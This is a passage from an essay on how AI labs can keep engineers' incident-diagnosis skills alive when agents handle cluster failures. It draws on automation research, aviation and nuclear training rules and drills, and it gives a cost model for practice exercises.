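No simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, and engineers may not know how the system would behave even in a fault they can predict. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. A trainer can use rare events that the trainee doesn't know about, so that the trainee practises reasoning from the information available. One general strategy is to restart a run several times from the same checkpoint to see whether the fault returns at the same step, which can help with faults that nobody has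 met before.

Bainbridge also speculated that a display can be too easy to read. People remember information better when they have to think about its meaning, so an operator who reads a display without effort may learn little about the process behind it. If she is right, an agent's report that gives the cause, the evidence and the fix on one page is a poor way to learn about a cluster.

Bainbridge's last remedy is to design automation that fails obviously, because people have trouble noticing a gradual decline. OpenAI's training network is designed to degrade gradually, and stopping a job at every broken link to get the engineers' attention would be absurd. But software can keep a run going and still alert people when, for example, it has removed several groups of machines in a month without finding anything wrong with them. Such alerts help engineers maintain situation awareness, but don't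 give them practice.

### Four ways to practise on a cluster

A lab could copy the period of manual control by having engineers work some shifts without agents. Two results from Google's online services give a rough idea of how much longer incidents would last. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that showing engineers an AI-written hypothesis cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%, and that AI-assembled dashboards cut it by about 44% for the incidents they covered. An incident that takes an hour with either kind of help would take 67 minutes without the hypothesis, or 107 minutes without the dashboards. On 9,600 GPUs, the delay would waste about 1,100 to 7,500 GPU-hours per incident.

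Most of this waste is avoidable. The software can restart the run as usual, and an engineer can then work without an agent to diagnose the machines it removed. The engineer gets no practice at mitigation, but that matters little. This approach also lets engineers practice on failures that automation has already resolved. Reflection's team had 99 failures in about four weeks, and automation resolved all but ten. The practice mainly counters skill decay, though newcomers can also learn from it if they work beside someone experienced. Engineers who follow the run during such a shift will also know its current state, at least until the shift ends.

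Engineers can also practise on faults that a colleague has put into a small or idle cluster. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond*, a guide to training the engineers who keep its services running, recommends contained but realistic breakages that trainees fix with the real monitoring tools. It warns against leaving their first repair until they are on call. Google also breaks parts of its live services on purpose. According to Google Cloud, these tests use capacity that isn't needed at the time, and Google ends them early if engineers can't find the fix quickly. A lab could use its spare servers in the same way, as long as the exercise stops when a training run needs them.

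Injected faults are most useful for teaching skills that newcomers would otherwise never acquire, because a trainer can simulate a worn network link for someone in their first month. They also help against skill decay, but not against loss of situation awareness. People in an exercise expect a fault, so some exercises should contain none. Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a machine if someone artificially makes it fail more often. A lab that wants engineers to practise catching an agent's mistakes should therefore plant wrong answers only in exercises, never in live incidents.

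Some faults appear only at full scale. Engineers can practice handling these by replaying past incidents with the answer hidden. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* recommends re-creating real incidents as role-play and describes Google's version, the Wheel of Misfortune. For a training run, the instructor would hide everything people wrote after the failure began. Like injected faults, replays are useful for both newcomers and experienced engineers. Starting a replay with the real handover notes also teaches engineers to catch up on an unfamiliar run, so losing track of a run does less harm.

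The quickest method is for the engineer to write down a hypothesis before reading the agent's. He names a likely cause and one measurement that would rule it out, which might take five minutes. This works against skill decay and automation bias, and it makes him look at the current state of the run. Gan and Gan cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, can reduce overreliance on AI. That finding doesn't show whether people also keep their skill.

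The order in which an agent presents its findings may also matter. In the study of nurses that Reed describes, misleading AI did less damage when it gave only an explanation than when it recommended a conclusion. An agent could show its evidence first and name a cause only after the engineer has named one. However, Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer help worsened performance because operators still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. When thousands of GPUs are idle, it's probably better to restart the run first and write the hypothesis afterwards.

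### What aviation and large computer services have tried

In January 2013 the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had found an increase in manual handling errors, issued *Manual Flight Operations* (2013). In it, the FAA encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low, and to include manual flying in training and proficiency checks. This advice is not a rule and sets no minimum amount of practice. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually, as Gan and Gan report. In May 2017 the FAA again urged airlines to encourage manual flying, according to Werfelman's *Maintaining Manual Skills* (2017).

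EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European Union's aviation regulator, reports that in June 2025 some airlines still required full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA is more cautious than the FAA about manual flying practice on normal flights. It wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise, and to use flight data to check how precisely they fly. Neither regulator's advice reports whether pilots who followed it flew better. A lab that only encourages engineers to work without agents might also not know how much anyone practises.

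Some regulators set minimums instead. Gan and Gan describe the American rule for nuclear reactor operators, who must perform the operator's duties on at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short has to work 40 hours under supervision before returning, and everyone takes an operating test each year. On a cluster, a lab would have to count diagnoses rather than shifts. If eight engineers share a rota with two on call at any time, each is on call for about 23 days a quarter and may have nothing to diagnose on most of them.

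Operators of large computer services have run drills for many years. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes Google's annual company-wide disaster test, which lasts several days. The most informative account of a drill's value comes from a real outage. On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet, after a bug in the tool that should have blocked it let it through. *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021) explains that the failure also broke many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate. Some engineers had to travel to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down.

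The engineers then had to restore the services without causing new crashes. Power use in individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have put the electrical systems at risk. They had prepared for this in "storm" drills, in which Facebook takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. The restart caused no further system-wide failure. But Facebook had never simulated the loss of the whole network between its data centres, so the drills seem to have helped only with the restart. Facebook doesn't estimate how much time they saved.

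Reed recommends simulations and game days, in which teams break a system on purpose to practise their response, so that engineers have strategies ready to buy time in an incident. The participants in InfoQ's discussion also want companies to invest in such exercises, but neither source gives a measured effect. Better evidence comes from medicine, where a 2011 review of studies cited by Gan and Gan found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training.

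Palcuie is "genuinely worried" about the loss of practice but proposes no programme to prevent it. His team checks Claude's incident reports, and its on-call engineers post each step of their debugging in a shared channel, which may also help. Newcomers can follow that channel, and Palcuie says experienced responders got good partly by watching other people debug. However, he used to have less experienced engineers write the report after an incident so that they would learn how the system worked, and Claude now writes the first draft. A lab could let Claude assemble the timeline and have the newcomer explain the causes.

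### How much skill to hold in reserve

A lab also has to decide how much skill is enough. Gan and Gan propose a way to calculate this for an organisation that uses people and an automated checker to catch a particular kind of error. They measure how well someone tells errors from correct work with an index called *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct work wrongly flagged).

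The function *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is −1.645. Someone who flagged everything would catch every error but would not score well because of the second term.

In their model, the square of *d*′ is the sum of what untrained people can see, what expertise adds, and what the checker adds. Suppose a team wrongly flags 5% of correct work, with or without its checker, and catches 50% of errors without it. The team's *d*′ without the checker is then 1.645, or 2.71 when squared. Untrained people would have a squared score of 0.25, so the team's expertise adds 2.46. With the checker, the team catches 91.1% of errors and its squared score rises to 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25. To catch 90% of errors without the checker, the team would need expertise that adds 8.31, more than three times what its expertise adds now.

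Expertise also fades, and new training takes time to work. If a team loses 10% of its expertise each period and new training first helps after four periods, the team has to get through the current period and the next three on the expertise it already has. It must therefore start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.37 times the expertise it needs. Retraining people after the checker has failed can't replace this reserve.

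A company that minimises its expected costs may keep too little human skill. In Gan and Gan's example, requiring the organisation to be able to catch at least half of the errors at any time raises its costs by about 15% if it has the best checker, and by nothing if it has a weaker one. The requirement gets more expensive as the checker improves because the organisation would otherwise have let more of its people's skill lapse.

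People can make up for some missing skill by accepting more false alarms. When the organisation with the best checker loses it, its staff at first catch 21.5% of errors if they flag 5% of correct work, and 50.6% if they flag 20%. ByteDance accepts false alarms when it removes whole groups of machines, some of them healthy, so a lab that can spare healthy machines needs less skill to handle ordinary hangs.

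These percentages come from a simulation. The model assumes that people and the checker contribute independent evidence, but engineers and agents mostly read the same logs, so they may miss the same faults. It also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has stopped working. Finally, it deals with yes-or-no decisions, so it is better suited to judging whether faulty hardware caused a jump in the loss than to finding which of 1,200 servers is responsible.

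Gan and Gan want organisations to test people, with and without the checker, on known errors planted in correct work. A test with 100 errors and 100 clean cases measures the squared score with a standard error of about 0.8. That is precise enough to show that the team above scores far below what it needs to catch 90% of errors, but not to detect the 0.37 it might lose in one period. Engineers on a small rota could find out whether their skill is grossly inadequate, but would need years of results to detect a slow decline.

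### What practice has to save

Suppose a rota of eight engineers does one exercise a month, either a replay or an injected fault. All quantities and prices in this example are assumptions. An engineer's time costs $300 an hour, or roughly $600,000 a year, and a GPU-hour costs $2.

| Yearly item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' practice | 8 engineers × 12 exercises × 4 hours | $115,200 |
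| Preparing the exercises | 12 exercises × 16 hours | $57,600 |
| GPUs for the exercises | 8 engineers × 12 exercises × 64 GPUs × 2 hours | $24,576 |
| Total | | $197,376 |

At $2 each, the total would buy 98,688 GPU-hours. The number of hours by which practice has to shorten outages is

yearly cost of practice ÷ (number of GPUs × price of a GPU-hour).

For a 9,600-GPU run this comes to 10.3 hours a year, so the programme would pay for itself if it cut one 24-hour outage a year to under 14 hours. If such an outage happened only once in three years, practice would have to save almost 31 hours on it, which is impossible because the outage lasts only 24. In the invented incident with the worn network link, the experienced team finished seven hours sooner, so the programme would need two such incidents a year to cover its cost.

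Whether practice pays for itself depends most on the size of the cluster. It has to save only about an hour a year with 100,000 GPUs, but 196 hours, more than eight days, with 504. Engineers on a small cluster would therefore do better to rely on written hypotheses, which cost almost nothing. The result also depends on prices. If engineers' time were worth twice as much, practice would have to save 19.3 hours on the 9,600-GPU run.

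The risk of silent data corruption could justify the programme by itself. A lost week on 9,600 GPUs wastes 1.6 million GPU-hours, about 16 times the yearly cost of practice. The exercises would break even if they cut the yearly chance of losing a week by about six percentage points, for instance from 10% to 4%. But the chance may already be lower than 6%. The calculation also assumes that the exercises work, which nobody has measured on a training cluster.

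### Objections to paying for practice

Exercises may not resemble the incidents that engineers will face, a weakness that Facebook's drills shared. But many novel incidents have familiar parts that people can practise, such as bringing a large system back safely or judging whether two readings can both be true. A lab can check whether practice carries over to unfamiliar faults by keeping a few kinds of fault out of the exercises and testing engineers on them once a year. If engineers improve only on the kinds they have practised, the lab should change the exercises or stop paying for them.

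Competition makes it harder to find time for practice. When a colleague reports a problem late at night, Sachin Malhotra of Anthropic now asks Claude instead of starting an hour-long investigation. Few people would go back to the slower way by choice. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a study of Anthropic's own staff in which agents spent more time waiting for human input than working. If human attention is what limits a lab's progress, an hour of an engineer's time is worth more than the lab pays for it, so the example above understates the cost of practice. Hochstein notes, though, that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

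When someone in Reed's audience asked how to get people to keep skills they no longer have an incentive to keep, he had no clear answer. Labs have a stronger incentive to maintain these skills for training runs than organisations have for many other automated systems, because the lab itself pays for its idle GPUs. In Gan and Gan's example, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from missed errors catches 23% of them when its checker fails, while one that bears all the harm catches 50%. But a manager who has to meet a release date may cancel exercises that would not bring benefits until next year. Engineers may be easier to persuade, since Bainbridge knew of a plant where the night-shift operators switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

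Agents may also improve so quickly that engineers turn out not to have needed the practice, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues would probably argue. But their own agent still passes an incident to a person when it can't find the cause, and Bainbridge expected people to need more training as such cases became rarer.

A lab doesn't have to predict how fast agents will improve, because it pays for practice one year at a time. It can also test agents on recorded incidents with hidden answers, so these would stay useful if it stopped training people. It could sensibly stop once an agent working alone handles new failures as well as the same agent working with practised engineers. If it stops too early, it can resume the exercises within a month, but the engineers will take longer to regain their skill.
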